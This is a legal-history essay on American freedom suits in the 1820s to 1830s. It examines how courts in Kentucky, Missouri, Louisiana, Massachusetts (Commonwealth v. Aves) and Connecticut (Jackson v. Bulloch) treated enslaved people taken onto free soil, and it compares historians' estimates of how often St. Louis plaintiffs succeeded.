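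The test in *Winny* was whether the owner intended to reside in the territory, and the length of the stay was evidence of that intention. If "the length of his residence there" convinced a jury that an owner meant to live in the territory with his slave, he had in effect declared the slave free. Tompkins doubted that anyone seriously expected the rule to cover travellers. He also allowed Winny real damages, based on the value of her work, with more for any ill treatment.

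The Supreme Court of Louisiana had reached a similar result six months earlier in *Lunsford v. Coquillon* (1824). The plaintiff's owner had moved from Kentucky to Ohio, intending to live there, and she had served in his household for several years. When she tried to claim her freedom, he forced her back to Kentucky. She was later in Ohio again, and then in Louisiana, where she sued the man who had acquired her. Judge Martin argued that the ban on freeing runaways in the Constitution's fugitive slave clause would have been pointless unless states could free people whose owners brought them.

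The owner's side argued that Ohio's constitution gave the enslaved woman only a right to ask an Ohio court for freedom. Martin answered that, under this rule, a man whose Kentucky owner had let him go to live free in Ohio would have to sue for his freedom the first time the owner visited Cincinnati. If the owner never came, or died first, slavery would continue indefinitely in a state whose constitution prohibited it. Martin concluded that a slave became free as soon as her owner moved to Ohio intending to reside there, and that she could not be free in one state and a slave in another. He cited the Kentucky decision in support.

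All three courts treated freedom as something the owner had brought about. Mills attributed Lydia's freedom to "the voluntary and unequivocal acts of her master", and Martin compared the move to Ohio to a deed of emancipation. That probably made the rule easier for slave-state judges to accept, because their law already recognized an owner's power to free people. But the owner's intent to free was a fiction, since Whitesides never meant to free Winny. Martin addressed this difficulty openly in *Frank v. Powell* (1838), another Louisiana Supreme Court case, by presuming that everyone consents to the necessary legal consequences of their acts.

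### From the owner's home to the slave's work in Missouri

If freedom depended on where an owner meant to live, an owner could stay in Missouri and send enslaved people across the river to work without freeing them. The Supreme Court of Missouri considered several versions of this arrangement between 1828 and 1836.

François La Grange lost the earliest of these suits. His owner in St. Louis, Pascal Cerré, would sell him only to a buyer who would take him away from the city. Pierre Chouteau lived in St. Louis and wanted La Grange, so he had Pierre Menard of Kaskaskia, Illinois, buy him for $600 and transfer him to Chouteau some months later. In the meantime, Menard sent La Grange to a mine in Missouri and then put him to work on a keelboat running to New Orleans. The boat stopped at Kaskaskia three times, for about two weeks in total, and La Grange helped unload it during one stop.

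In *La Grange v. Chouteau* (1828), the court held that these stops did not amount to residence. Judge Wash wrote that an Illinois owner who employed a slave in Missouri mines, or on boats that occasionally loaded in Illinois, did nothing to establish slavery in Illinois. The scheme had deceived Cerré, but it was not meant to evade the Ordinance. If it had been, Wash added, "any sort of residence" that the owner contrived or permitted for that purpose would have freed La Grange. The court still treated intention as decisive, but it now counted an intention to evade the law as well as an intention to settle.

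In *Vincent v. Duncan* (1830), the court heard the appeal of a slave named Vincent. According to the evidence, he had worked for hire at a saltworks near Shawneetown, Illinois, from 1817 to 1825. Twitty reads this decision and the one in Ralph's case three years later as establishing that an owner who hired a slave out in Illinois freed him by doing so, even if the owner lived elsewhere.

Ralph had also worked at an Illinois saltworks, but his former owner's brother testified that he "hired his own time", finding the work himself, and went there of his own accord. The trial judge told the jury that Ralph needed to prove his owner's assent to his living in Illinois. In *Ralph v. Duncan* (1833), Tompkins accepted that assent was necessary but said a jury could infer it from the circumstances. He thought an owner who let a slave go to Illinois to hire himself out broke the Ordinance just as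 much as one who settled there with him, and that morally it was much worse, because the owner was not there to supervise. The judges ordered a new trial and said Ralph had enough evidence to win it. The Missouri State Archives' *Ralph, a man of color v. Coleman Duncan* wrongly describes him as free at this point.

Later in 1833 the court went considerably further, in a suit that a slave named Julia had brought against Samuel McKinney in March 1831. Julia's earlier owner, Lucinda Carrington, was moving from Kentucky to Pike County, Illinois, and a neighbour who wanted to buy Julia warned her that Julia would be free there. Carrington replied that she would not keep Julia in Illinois but would hire her out in Missouri. She reached Pike County in late October 1829, bought land, and kept Julia with her until about 1 December, hiring her out for about two days in that time. She then sent Julia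 thirty miles to Louisiana, Missouri, to work. When Julia fell ill, Carrington brought her back to Illinois until she recovered, and afterwards sold her to McKinney in St. Louis.

In *Julia v. McKinney* (1833), the trial judge had instructed the jury that Julia was not free if Carrington never meant Illinois to be Julia's residence. This was close to the test in Winny's case, but Chief Justice McGirk held that it was wrong. Illinois was by now a state, and its constitution forbade the introduction of slavery. McGirk reasoned that Carrington had introduced slavery by keeping Julia there for a month and treating her as a slave, and that denying any intention to do so would not change that.

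McGirk allowed an exception for travellers. He thought the U.S. Constitution gave every citizen a right to cross Illinois with his property, including slaves, for as long as the crossing required by the usual means of travel. An owner could stop for swollen streams, a broken wagon or serious sickness in the family, if he tried to overcome the obstacle and set off again as soon as he could. "Something of the nature of necessity", not just convenience, had to cause the delay. McKinney's lawyers suggested that Carrington, as a widow and a newcomer, might have lacked the means to send Julia on at once, but McGirk thought this was only a matter of convenience. He declined to decide whether the later stay to recover from illness would have mattered.

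The two days' work gave Julia a separate ground for claiming freedom. The Illinois constitution forbade anyone to hire a person bound to labor in another state, except at the saltworks, and freed anyone hired in violation of the rule. McGirk saw no difference in principle between two days and a hundred. This part of the decision depended on wording that the Northwest Ordinance did not contain, so it supports a general rule about labor less strongly than it appears to.

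Wash agreed that Julia should have a new trial, because the trial judge had kept the jury from deciding the facts about the hiring, but he objected to dropping the owner's intention from the test. He argued that under the majority's approach a traveller might lose a slave who brushed an innkeeper's boots one night for twelve and a half cents or half a pint of whiskey. He also argued that an owner's care for a sick slave would become "a sort of crime". The boots example is a fair objection to the hiring rule, since McGirk set no minimum. The sickness example is weaker, because McGirk had expressly excused serious illness on the road and left Julia's convalescence undecided.

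*Rachael v. Walker* (1836) tested the necessity exception. In 1830 J. B. W. Stockton, an army officer at Fort Snelling, in what is now Minnesota, had an agent buy Rachael in St. Louis. She served his family at the fort for a year and then at Prairie du Chien, east of the Mississippi, until 1834, when he took her to St. Louis and sold her. Hamilton Gamble, representing the man who now held her, admitted that such a residence would ordinarily have freed her. But he argued that because Stockton had been ordered to live where he did, the residence was a necessity of the kind McGirk had described.

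Rachael's lawyer, Spalding, replied that the army had ordered Stockton to be at the fort but had not ordered him to keep a slave there. The judges called this a complete answer. McGirk wrote that if military orders were an excuse, an officer could repeal the Ordinance and the laws of every free state for his own convenience. It also made no difference that Rachael had worked only as a family servant. The law entitled officers to servants but did not authorize them to use slaves as servants where slavery was illegal. The court sent the case back for a new trial. According to a St. Louis Beacon review (2012) of Anthony Sestric's book *57 Years*, Rachael became free and then sued successfully for her son's freedom.

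A year later, by Twitty's account, *Wilson v. Melvin* confirmed that an unnecessary delay on the way across free soil could free a slave. The court was thus accepting much shorter stays than Winny's three or four years. But it had not held that any work in a free state was enough, and the judges in Rachael's case still cited La Grange's with approval. In *Nat v. Ruddle* (1834), the trial judge told the jury that an owner who used a man as a slave in Illinois, or let others do so, had freed him. He added that merely being on free soil did not free a slave, nor did a voluntary visit or an escape.

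Lawyers and later writers have often made these decisions sound more uniform than they were. In *Strader v. Graham*, a case about three enslaved musicians from Kentucky, the steamboat owners being sued needed to show that the men had already become free. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's report, the owners' lawyers quoted the remark about "any sort of residence" from La Grange's case without mentioning that La Grange lost. They also claimed that the length of residence was immaterial in all the decisions they cited, including Winny's, where it was the main evidence of intention. St. Louis Freedom Suits similarly describes "once free, always free" as covering a move to free soil "for any length of time". That is too broad for Missouri, where the judges always made an exception for travellers.

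### The owner's consent and brief stays in Louisiana

Louisiana's judges put more weight on whether the owner had agreed. In *Louis v. Cabarrus* (1834), a jury had freed a man who had lived in Ohio for two or three years. The Supreme Court of Louisiana thought the verdict was right but ordered a new trial because of the instructions the jury had received. It held that proof of residence alone was not enough, because owners kept their rights over a person who had gone to Ohio against their will or without their knowledge. Permission to work there did not free anyone until the person went.

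Missouri had a similar rule. In *Milly v. Smith* (1828), the judges said that a woman who had lived in Indiana and Illinois was not free unless her legal owner had connived at her removal from Kentucky. The rule fitted the idea that freedom came from the owner's act, and it distinguished these cases from those of fugitives. But it also required plaintiffs to prove what the owner had known, sometimes many years earlier.

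The Louisiana court later softened this requirement. Elizabeth Thomas, who was ill, had asked to go from Kentucky to a doctor in Shawneetown, Illinois, and an overseer sent her while the owner was away. She lived there for about four years, in a house that the owner kept and sometimes visited. In *Thomas v. Generis* (1840), the judges inferred that he must have known and agreed. An Illinois judge had testified that she would not be free if she had consented to live there as a slave, because her servitude would then have been voluntary. The Louisiana judges rejected this because a slave "has no will" in law and so could not consent. This doctrine usually worked against enslaved people, but here it prevented an owner from using Thomas's request against her.

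The Louisiana decisions on short stays are harder to reconcile. In *Marie Louise v. Marot* (1836), a mother claimed freedom for her daughter because the girl's owners had once taken her to France. Two witnesses testified that French law freed a slave on arrival, and the jury believed them. Judge Mathews held that after "being free for one moment in France" the girl could not become a slave again. He did not ask how long the family had stayed or whether they meant to live there.

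The lawyers in *Strader*, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's report, summarized this decision as holding that a temporary stay freed a slave if it was for "any other purpose than a mere passage" through the country. Mathews's opinion contains no exception for mere passage. Louisiana's judges had noted Kentucky's rule for travellers in Lunsford's case, but had left the point undecided because her owner was a settler. In Frank's case, they found it unnecessary to say whether birth in transit made him free. He was born in Pittsburgh while sickness and bad weather held up his mother's owner on a journey. Louisiana might well have adopted an exception for mere passage, but these decisions did not establish one.

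Frank won on another ground. As a boy he had worked for an innkeeper in Cincinnati, under an agreement to free him once his wages reached $150, and had run away after a few weeks. Martin held that the owner had meant him to live in Ohio indefinitely, and that this intention freed him. This ground is narrower than "one moment in France", although the court cited both as good law in 1840.

The earlier example of Ann, whose Kentucky owner took her across Illinois on the way to St. Louis, shows how the states differed. None of the courts had exactly her case, so the outcomes below are inferences from their opinions.

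| Ann's stay in Illinois | Kentucky, after 1820 | Missouri, after 1833 | Louisiana, after 1836 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days waiting for ice to clear | Not free | Not free | Undecided |
| Six weeks while her owner collects a debt | Not free | Probably free | Uncertain |
| A year's work on land he has acquired, with his permanent home still in Kentucky | Probably free | Free | Probably free |

The states differ most clearly over the six-week stay. In Kentucky, Mills expressly protected sojourners. In Missouri, McGirk would probably have considered debt collecting a convenience rather than a necessity, and freed Ann. If her owner had also hired her out to an Illinois farmer for a day, McGirk's reading of the Illinois constitution would have freed her on that ground too. Missouri's judges abandoned these rules in 1852, and the courts of Kentucky and Louisiana had retreated from theirs by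 then.

### The St. Louis records

In *Missouri Law, Politics and the Dred Scott Case*, Wolff (2007) counts eleven decisions before 1852 in which Missouri's highest court affirmed that residence on free soil ended slavery, and credits them largely to McGirk and Tompkins. These decisions came out of several hundred suits in the St. Louis trial court. The 282 suits in Twitty's study involved 241 plaintiffs, 45 of whom filed more than once. At least 137 plaintiffs, or 57 percent, relied on having lived on free soil. At least 71 claimed to have been born free and 61 to have been freed earlier, with some overlap. Residence probably mattered even more than these figures suggest, because some plaintiffs claimed free birth on the ground that their mothers had become free by living in Illinois.

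Published estimates of the share of plaintiffs who won vary considerably. Hays (2022), in *Stories of enslaved Missourians were forgotten for decades*, reports a St. Louis judge's figure of nearly a third. The National Park Service's *Freedom Suits* gives less than half, and Winn's *Rescuing History*, a former state archivist's account of how the files came to light, gives nearly half. Most of the disagreement comes from dividing by different totals. Counts by three other historians, reported secondhand, help show this: Kelly Kennington's in Bunk's *The Remarkable Story of Mattie J. Jackson*, Lea VanderVelde's in Kirkus Reviews, and Sestric's in the St. Louis Beacon.

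| Historian | Total | Won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitty, all plaintiffs | 241 plaintiffs | 97 | 40% |
| Twitty, known outcomes only | 209 plaintiffs | 97 | 46% |
| Kennington, in Bunk | 287 suits | 110 people | 38% |
| VanderVelde, in Kirkus Reviews | 239 litigants | More than 100 | Over 41% |
| Sestric, in the St. Louis Beacon | 168 verdicts | 85 | 51% |

The judge's figure of a third may come from dividing about 100 winners by a round total of 300 suits. But that total counts some people twice, and dividing by it treats every unknown outcome as a loss. Sestric's share is higher because he counted only cases with a recorded verdict. Dividing his 85 winners by the more than 400 suits he found in the state archives gives only 21 percent. The best single figure for St. Louis is about 40 percent, and the true share could be higher because the outcome is unknown for 32 of Twitty's plaintiffs.

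None of these figures is a success rate for residence claims. Twitty reports that people who claimed free birth won significantly more often than other claimants, so the rate for residence alone was presumably below the overall figure.

It is also unclear how plaintiffs' success rate changed over time. The Missouri State Archives' *History of Slave Freedom Suits in Missouri* calls the years from 1824 to 1844 a "golden age". According to the St. Louis Beacon, Sestric's table shows plaintiffs winning 21 of the first 26 verdicts, through 1825, then losing more often than not, and winning none of nine verdicts after 1848. Kennington's *River of Injustice* (2009) instead found that plaintiffs succeeded at higher rates in the 1840s and 1850s than before. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless many later plaintiffs became free without a recorded verdict, or most of the gains came early in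 the 1840s. An 1845 statute may have contributed to the higher rates by discouraging people with weaker claims, since it ended damages for successful plaintiffs and, as Brophy notes, allowed judges to demand security for costs.

The plaintiff had the burden of proof throughout, and the 1845 statute also presumed that a Black person was a slave. In a residence case the plaintiff had to prove where he or she had lived, for how long or doing what work, and that the owner had agreed to it. Plaintiffs relied on white witnesses who had known them in Illinois or had heard an owner talk. One witness in Ralph's case, aged twenty-one, recalled that when he was about seven he had heard his uncle mention the saltworks.

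The surviving files contain little about why people won or lost. Nobody transcribed the trials and the judges gave no reasons, so when a plaintiff claimed both residence and an earlier emancipation, it is often impossible to tell which claim succeeded. Lawyers or clerks wrote the petitions with the legal requirements in mind. The plaintiffs' cases were also not all independent. By Twitty's count, nearly 30 percent of plaintiffs sued in groups of mothers, children and grandchildren, whose claims often depended on the same few years in Illinois.

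The files also cannot show what proportion of people with a good claim became free. Most enslaved people in the region never sued, and those who did had often lived in St. Louis for years first. Some owners may have freed people who threatened to go to court, and others sold them before they could sue. Sestric found that an owner could evade a court order against removing a plaintiff by transferring the plaintiff to someone else, who would then take him or her down the river.

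## Commonwealth v. Aves and the temporary visitor, 1836

By 1836 judges in several slave states had freed people whose owners had settled on free soil, but Kentucky's judges had expressly protected owners who were only visiting. Massachusetts had abolished slavery without making a rule for visitors. In August 1836 its highest court held that a visiting owner could not keep an enslaved person there even for one summer.

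### Med's arrival in Boston

Mary Slater of New Orleans came to Boston in May 1836 to see her father, Thomas Aves. She brought a girl of about six named Med, whom her husband, Samuel Slater, held as a slave under Louisiana law. He also held Med's mother, who stayed behind. According to the New England Historical Society's *Boston Ladies Free the Child Med From Slavery*, Mary Slater meant to go home within a few months but fell ill. She moved to nearby Roxbury for her health and left Med at her father's house on Pinckney Street until she was ready to travel.

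The Boston Female Anti-Slavery Society, which had both Black and white members, heard about Med in August. Its members tried to persuade Slater to leave the girl at an asylum for Black children. When that failed, they set out to prove that Med was a slave and that Slater intended to take her back. The National Park Service's *Site of Thomas Aves Home* (2023) recounts that members seem to have got into the house by posing as Sunday school recruiters. Levin Harris then applied for habeas corpus on Med's behalf. The Liberator Files, a digest of the abolitionist newspaper, describes him as a Boston mariner.

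Ellis Gray Loring and Rufus Choate argued for Med's freedom. Charles P. Curtis and Benjamin R. Curtis represented Aves and, in effect, the Slaters. Benjamin Curtis later sat on the U.S. Supreme Court and dissented in Dred Scott's case. The two sides agreed on the facts, so the judges had only to decide the law. A Georgia newspaper printed a detailed account of the hearing that October.

### The case for the owner

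Benjamin Curtis began by arguing that Med, who was a slave under Louisiana law when she left the state, was still a slave. Louisiana treated slaves as property as well as persons, and by the general practice of nations, the law of the place where people acquired property determined their rights in it, even while they were visiting another country. On this view, Med still belonged to Samuel Slater while she was in Boston, as any other property of his would have.

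Curtis accepted two exceptions to comity. A state could refuse to apply another state's law if the law injured the state or its citizens, or if it was immoral. He argued that neither covered Med. Sending her home would injure no citizen of Massachusetts, because none had a legal interest in her. On morality, he argued that judges had to apply a legal standard, not their own opinions or those of professors of moral philosophy. The U.S. Constitution, the supreme law of the land, recognized slavery, so in his view a Massachusetts court could not call it immoral.

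That was probably his best argument. If judges could reject any foreign law they disapproved of, little would be left of comity, and Massachusetts judges accepted a duty to return runaways. But the Constitution could recognize that some states had slavery without requiring the others to allow it within their borders.

Curtis also cited the laws of New York, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, which let visitors keep their slaves for a fixed period. These laws suggested that free states could tolerate visits by slaveholders, but also that visitors needed a statute to protect them, and Massachusetts had none. Loring made a related point about a Pennsylvania case in which the court freed a man because his owner had stayed past the six-month limit. If comity protected visitors at all, Loring argued, it should have covered the extra months.

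The owner's lawyers also compared Med to a fugitive, according to an archive's summary of *Case of the Slave-Child, Med* (1836), a pamphlet report of the arguments. A runaway did not become free by reaching a free state, so they argued that Med should not either.

They also argued that Med wanted to go home to her mother and that the abolitionists were breaking up a family. Child, a writer who had helped to gather the evidence, recalled in *Letters of Lydia Maria Child* that one of them wiped his eyes at the thought. By her account, Loring replied that the Slaters intended to sell Med on the way home to pay for the trip. According to the New England Historical Society, he also suggested that they free the mother so that she could join her daughter in the North. Child may have embellished the scene, since the newspaper report describes both sides as "free from cant or declamation". The court's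 opinion does not support the story about a sale and mentions only a plan to take Med back to Louisiana as a slave.

### Loring and Choate's reply

Loring argued that comity had never extended to slavery. A year earlier, bad weather had driven a Charleston ship with slaves on board into Bermuda, and a court there had released them on habeas corpus. He quoted Joseph Story, a U.S. Supreme Court justice and leading legal writer, as saying that the English rule was part of the common law of the free states, except where the fugitive slave clause altered it. Loring said the North had never conceded anything beyond that clause. He was sure that Massachusetts would have rejected a Constitution that let slaveholders bring their slaves through the state.

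He also argued that where the Constitution did not bind the judges, they should enforce the law of God, which was against slavery. The judges did not adopt this argument. Choate added little legal argument of his own, but he warned that if one planter could bring a slave to Massachusetts, every planter could. The chief justice used much the same argument against comity.

### Shaw's argument

The court heard the case on a Friday, and Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw announced the decision for Med the next day, 27 August. In the full opinion he wrote later, *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), Shaw defined the question as whether a citizen of a slave state who came "for any temporary purpose of business or pleasure", and stayed some time without acquiring a domicile, could hold a slave brought as a personal attendant and take the slave home against his or her will. The Slaters claimed no other power of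 an owner in Massachusetts.

Shaw had supposed that the state's courts had already settled whether a visitor's slave could go free, since most lawyers believed the slave could if the owner had come voluntarily and unnecessarily. But he found no reported decision, and the encyclopedia entry *Commonwealth v. Aves* (Levy, 1986) calls the question unprecedented. Shaw also had no statute to apply, unlike Pennsylvania's judges, who had been deciding visitors' cases since 1794.

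Shaw started from the general rule that slavery had been abolished in Massachusetts. It had crept into the colony by custom. Exactly how it ended was, he thought, a matter of curiosity, because everyone agreed that the state constitution of 1780 had abolished it if nothing earlier had. The constitution's declaration of rights began by stating that all men are born free and equal. An owner therefore needed an exception, and Shaw could think of only two possible sources for one, comity and the U.S. Constitution.

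Shaw conceded a good deal to the South on comity. He considered slavery contrary to natural right but, following English and American decisions on the slave trade, not contrary to the law of nations. He said Massachusetts judges had to accept Louisiana's slave law as valid in Louisiana. A Boston court would enforce a promissory note given for a slave in New Orleans. It would also give a remedy to a foreign owner whom a Massachusetts citizen had wronged on the high seas, as an English court had done when it compensated a Spaniard for the capture of a ship carrying three hundred slaves.

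But a right that depended on local law ended where that law ended. Shaw relied on Lord Mansfield's reasoning in Somerset's case and on a later English decision about people who had escaped from a plantation in East Florida to a British warship. Their owner could not recover damages from the ship's commander, because the owner's right came from Florida law and did not extend beyond Florida. Shaw also cited courts in two slave states that had treated slavery as dependent on local law, Kentucky's in Lydia's case and Louisiana's in Lunsford's, and Curtis could hardly dismiss their judges as abolitionists.

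This gave Shaw an answer to the claim that personal property follows its owner. If that were true of slaves, he reasoned, owners could take slavery into every country as long as one country allowed it. The maxim could apply only to things that all nations treat as property. Louisiana's legislature could provide that slaves were to be bought, sold and seized for debt like goods, but those rules applied only where Louisiana's law was in force and did not make a human being property in general. Luggage was different because every country recognizes some right of property in goods, much as every country recognizes marriage and parenthood.

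Under Shaw's test, property in people had to be something that every country accepted, and Massachusetts did not accept it. Curtis could have replied that slavery was not peculiar to Louisiana, but that would not have been enough. Shaw himself had said when he announced the decision, according to the newspaper report, that nearly all modern nations had slavery in their laws to some degree.

Shaw also objected that comity would let owners from every slave state bring enslaved people to Massachusetts and hold them there "for any length of time short of acquiring a domicil". The planter in the earlier example kept his domicile in Kentucky while he held Ann at work in Illinois for a year, so comity would have let him do the same in Massachusetts. Pennsylvania's legislature had avoided this problem by setting a limit in months, which a court could not easily do. Shaw could have limited comity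 to visits of a reasonable length, but he did not discuss that option. His premises left little room for it, since Massachusetts law forbade holding an innocent person by force even for a week.

The Constitution was the remaining source for an exception. Shaw held that the fugitive slave clause covered people who had escaped and could not reasonably apply to people whom their owners had brought. He treated the clause as a bargain between states that wanted to extend the rights of slaveholders and states that wanted to restrict them. He reasoned that both sides must have chosen the words carefully, so judges should not stretch them. In his remarks from the bench, he compared the clause to a treaty between a military nation with conscription and a peaceful neighbour. The neighbour might agree to send back runaway conscripts to avoid constant wars, but its judges would read the treaty strictly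 because conscription violated their own country's principles.

Shaw thought that this reading gave owners enough security. A slave state could make whatever laws it liked about slaves within its borders, and its citizens needed help from other states only when someone escaped. He cited Justice Bushrod Washington's decisions in the cases of Pierce Butler's servant Ben and the planter Simmons. He also cited a Pennsylvania ruling that a runaway's child, born in that state, was free because the clause mentioned only the person who had fled. (He had no sympathy with abolitionists who argued that the clause was void because slavery was immoral. Independent nations could have made the same agreement by treaty, and he considered it binding.)

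He was similarly strict about exceptions that a free country made for itself. In 1716 Louis XV had allowed colonists to bring slaves to France for religious instruction or to learn a trade, subject to detailed regulations, and an owner who neglected them lost the slave. Simmons had lost his case in Pennsylvania by staying more than six months. In both places the owner had to qualify clearly for the exception, and Massachusetts had no exception for visitors.

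Shaw concluded that an owner who voluntarily brought a slave into Massachusetts had "no authority to detain him against his will" or to carry him away to be held in slavery. His opinion contains no grace period, so the New England Historical Society is wrong to write that he split his decision and let people bring slaves to the state for a limited time. The *Commercial Gazette*, a newspaper that Child quotes, understood the decision better. It accepted the ruling as good law but regretted it because Southern gentlemen were generous customers of the local hotels.

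### A change of status or a refusal to enforce

Shaw attributed the freedom of people in Med's position less to any change in their "status, or condition" than to the fact that no Massachusetts law authorized anyone to hold them, and several laws forbade it. Treading on the state's soil or breathing its air did not in itself change anything. The enslaved person could choose whether to use the law's protection.

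Suppose Ann's owner takes her to Boston for six weeks. While they are there, the distinction makes almost no difference. If she walks out of his lodgings, he cannot lawfully stop her, and if he locks her in, a judge will release her. The distinction matters when she goes back to Kentucky. If Massachusetts has changed her status, she can argue that she remains free wherever she goes. If Massachusetts has only refused to let her owner use force there, that refusal no longer protects her.

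The legal-history blogger elektratig (2007) points out in *Commonwealth v. Aves* that this made Shaw's reasoning narrower than that of some slave-state courts of the time. The courts that upheld the claims of Lydia, Winny and Lunsford had required the owner to settle on free soil, but they treated the resulting freedom as permanent. Under Shaw's reasoning, a visitor's slave could be free in Massachusetts from the first day, though perhaps only until she went home.

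A judge can say that an owner who settles in Ohio has chosen to live under Ohio's law and must accept what it does to his property. An owner who spends a few weeks in Boston has made no such choice, so it is harder to explain why the visit should permanently change a relationship that began in Louisiana and is about to resume there. Shaw asserted little power over status, so he could apply the rule to temporary visitors without claiming to decide who was a slave in New Orleans.

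Shaw did not always keep to the distinction. According to the newspaper report, he said in court that Med "immediately became free". His written opinion also summarized Lunsford's case with apparent approval, including the point that other states would have to respect the freedom she had gained. Abolitionists took the broader view. The *Vermont Telegraph*, as quoted in The Liberator Files, announced that any slave who came to a free state with the owner's consent was free "the moment his feet are on our soil". The publisher's description of Karen Woods Weierman's *The Case of the Slave-Child, Med* (2019) also contrasts Shaw's narrow ruling with the broad victory the Boston women claimed.

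### Return and necessary passage

During the argument someone had raised the question of a slave who came to Massachusetts and then willingly went home with the owner. Shaw said he gave no opinion on it, but added that it "would seem to follow as a necessary conclusion" from his reasoning that a person who waived the state's protection and returned to a slave state was still a slave. He cited Lord Stowell's decision against Grace James nine years earlier, and noted that some American courts had apparently decided the other way. He was leaning towards what other courts called reattachment, though on his theory the owner's right had never really detached.

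This reasoning applied only to a willing return. If Aves had put Med on a ship before anyone reached a judge, she would have waived nothing, and her removal would have been unlawful in Massachusetts. What she could have relied on in a Louisiana court is less clear. Louisiana's judges had freed Lunsford, whose owner forced her back to a slave state, because they thought Ohio's law had already ended her slavery. If a stay in Massachusetts had no effect on status, a person taken from Boston by force had a weaker claim than Lunsford.

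Willingness could also be hard to judge. Someone whose husband or children were still enslaved in New Orleans had a strong reason to go back, whatever he or she thought of slavery, and Shaw's theory would have treated going back as a waiver.

Shaw also gave no opinion on an owner who had to cross a free state while moving from one slave state to another, or who landed in one through accident or necessity, and who stayed no longer than he needed to. He thought that Massachusetts would probably never have to deal with such a case because of its location. In Missouri, McGirk had already said that an owner could make a necessary journey across Illinois. Shaw also excluded from his ruling an owner who had recaptured a runaway under the federal act and was taking the person home through a free state, since a law that gave the owner a right to recover the runaway also gave him the means.

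In 1844 Shaw heard a case in which the arrival was partly accidental. The Liberator reported that an owner in New Orleans had put a boy called John or George on the brig *Carib*, bound for Trinidad in Cuba. The authorities there would not let the boy land, and the captain, who had freight for Boston, sailed on with him aboard. Abolitionists obtained a writ of habeas corpus, and Shaw set the boy free. According to the report, the boy was not a fugitive because his owner's agent had brought him voluntarily. The decision went somewhat further than Med's case, since the owner had apparently never meant to send the boy to a free state. But the captain had come to Boston to deliver cargo, not because a storm or breakdown had forced him in, so Shaw still did not have to decide a case of real necessity.

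### A claimant too young to choose

Shaw's rule depended on what the enslaved person wanted. An owner could not hold people against their will, but an enslaved person could decline the law's help and go home. Med was six years old, and she may well have wanted her mother.

Shaw held that Med was too young to have a will in the eyes of the law, or to consent to leaving the state. Her mother could not decide for her, because as a slave she had "no will of her own and no power to act for her child". That left Med in the custody of the law, and the judges had only to decide who should look after her. Aves wanted custody so that the Slaters could take her back into slavery, and the court held that such custody was unlawful. It placed her with Loring, her lawyer, until a probate judge could appoint a guardian.

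Shaw's treatment of Med's mother is hard to reconcile with the rest of his opinion. He had contrasted slavery, which existed only by local law, with natural relations such as parent and child, which every country recognizes. Yet he allowed Louisiana's slave law to cancel the mother's say over her daughter's future. He may have felt that he had no alternative. The mother was in New Orleans and in Samuel Slater's power, so any wish that reached the court in her name might really have been Slater's.

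The women of the society gave Med the name Maria Somersett and sold workbags in honor of the case at their annual fair. She lived at the Samaritan Asylum, a Boston home for poor children, and, according to the National Park Service, never saw her mother again. When her health failed, Loring offered to pay for a full-time nurse and to send his own doctor, according to the New England Historical Society. She died at the asylum about two years after the decision.

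In *Commonwealth v. Taylor* (1841), a slaveholder tried to use the part of Shaw's reasoning that depended on consent. Mary Taylor of Arkansas had brought a boy named Anson, aged seven or eight, to Athol in central Massachusetts. Shaw recounted that she denied holding Anson as a slave while he was in the state, and promised to take him back to Arkansas only if he agreed. But she fully expected him to agree, and he would then have been a slave again. Shaw disregarded any consent Anson might give. A small child clings to the people he is used to seeing as his protectors, and Shaw did not think this amounted to an intelligent choice. The court handed Anson over to guardians whom a probate judge had already appointed.

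Shaw said that the rule was very different for people capable of judging their own interests, though he did not fix an age. A judge would examine them in private, and those who understood the choice could decide whether to return with the owner or go free. An adult who said nothing and went home might therefore remain a slave, while a young child stayed in Massachusetts whatever she said. Shaw did not explain why the court should favor freedom when it could not find out what a person wanted. One good reason is that a child who stayed could still decide to go back when she was older, whereas a child sent to Louisiana would probably never have had the chance to choose Massachusetts.

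## Short visits and passage through free states, 1837 to 1855

Shaw's rule in Med's case covered summer visitors to Massachusetts but left open the case of an owner who had to cross a free state between two slave states. Connecticut and Illinois protected owners who were only passing through, while Ohio protected them only on the Ohio River. In Philadelphia in 1855, a federal judge doubted that any state could refuse them passage.

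### Nancy Jackson's two years in Connecticut

James Bulloch of Georgia brought his family to Connecticut in 1835 so that its younger members could attend school there. He also brought Nancy Jackson, aged about 22, whom he held as a slave under Georgia law. He kept his domicile in Georgia and always meant to return there with her. She had been in Connecticut for almost two years when she applied for habeas corpus. According to Shoeleather History Project's *The Freedom Journey of Nancy Jackson* (2022), Bulloch at first argued that she did not want to be free, and a clergyman testified that he had heard her say she was satisfied. She told the court that she wanted her freedom.

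Connecticut's judges could not simply follow Shaw, because slavery was still legal in their state. The legislature had begun gradual abolition in 1784, but about 25 people were still enslaved there in 1837, according to *Jackson v. Bulloch and the End of Slavery in Connecticut*, and slavery lasted until 1848. The five judges agreed that the state constitution had freed nobody. The constitution declared men equal in rights "when they form a social compact", and the judges thought slaves were not parties to the compact.

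Jackson's claim therefore depended mainly on an act of 1774, which forbade anyone to bring a slave into the state "to be disposed of, left or sold". Bulloch had not sold her, and the judges split three to two on whether he had "left" her.

In *Jackson v. Bulloch* (1837), Chief Justice Williams held for the majority that Bulloch had "left" Jackson in Connecticut within the meaning of the state's law against importing slaves. Williams read "left" as "suffered to remain". He reasoned that an owner would hardly import a slave in order to abandon her, and that if "left" meant going away without her, an owner could keep any number of slaves in Connecticut as long as he stayed with them. He compared the statute to a law against leaving a smallpox patient in a town, which would apply even if the person who brought the patient stayed too. If an intention to return were enough to avoid the law, he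 added, a Connecticut farmer could hire a hundred slaves from the South for a term of years, and the contract itself would prove that he did not mean to keep them permanently.

Justice Bissell, dissenting, replied that nobody would say Bulloch had brought his own family to Connecticut to be left. He had found the same words in an act of 1750 about imported Indians, which let the importer avoid forfeiture by giving security to take them out again within a month. Bissell concluded that leaving people in the state meant not taking them out again. The act supports his reading of the word but does not help Bulloch much, since a legislature that allowed one month is unlikely to have meant to allow two years. Bissell had better evidence in the state's kidnapping law, which made an exception for people who came for "a temporary residence" and took their servants away again. Williams answered that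 the exception limited only that section and did not specify how long a temporary residence could last.

Bissell also complained that he could not tell when Jackson had become free. The majority accepted that she would have remained a slave if Bulloch had merely passed through with her, but Williams declined to fix a time. He wrote that everything depended on the circumstances, though two years was too long except in a case of "imperious necessity". He traced the exception for travellers to the politics of 1774, when New York and Massachusetts were still slave states and Connecticut did not want to offend them by obstructing their citizens' journeys. By 1837 neither state had slavery, so the reason he gave for the exception no longer applied.

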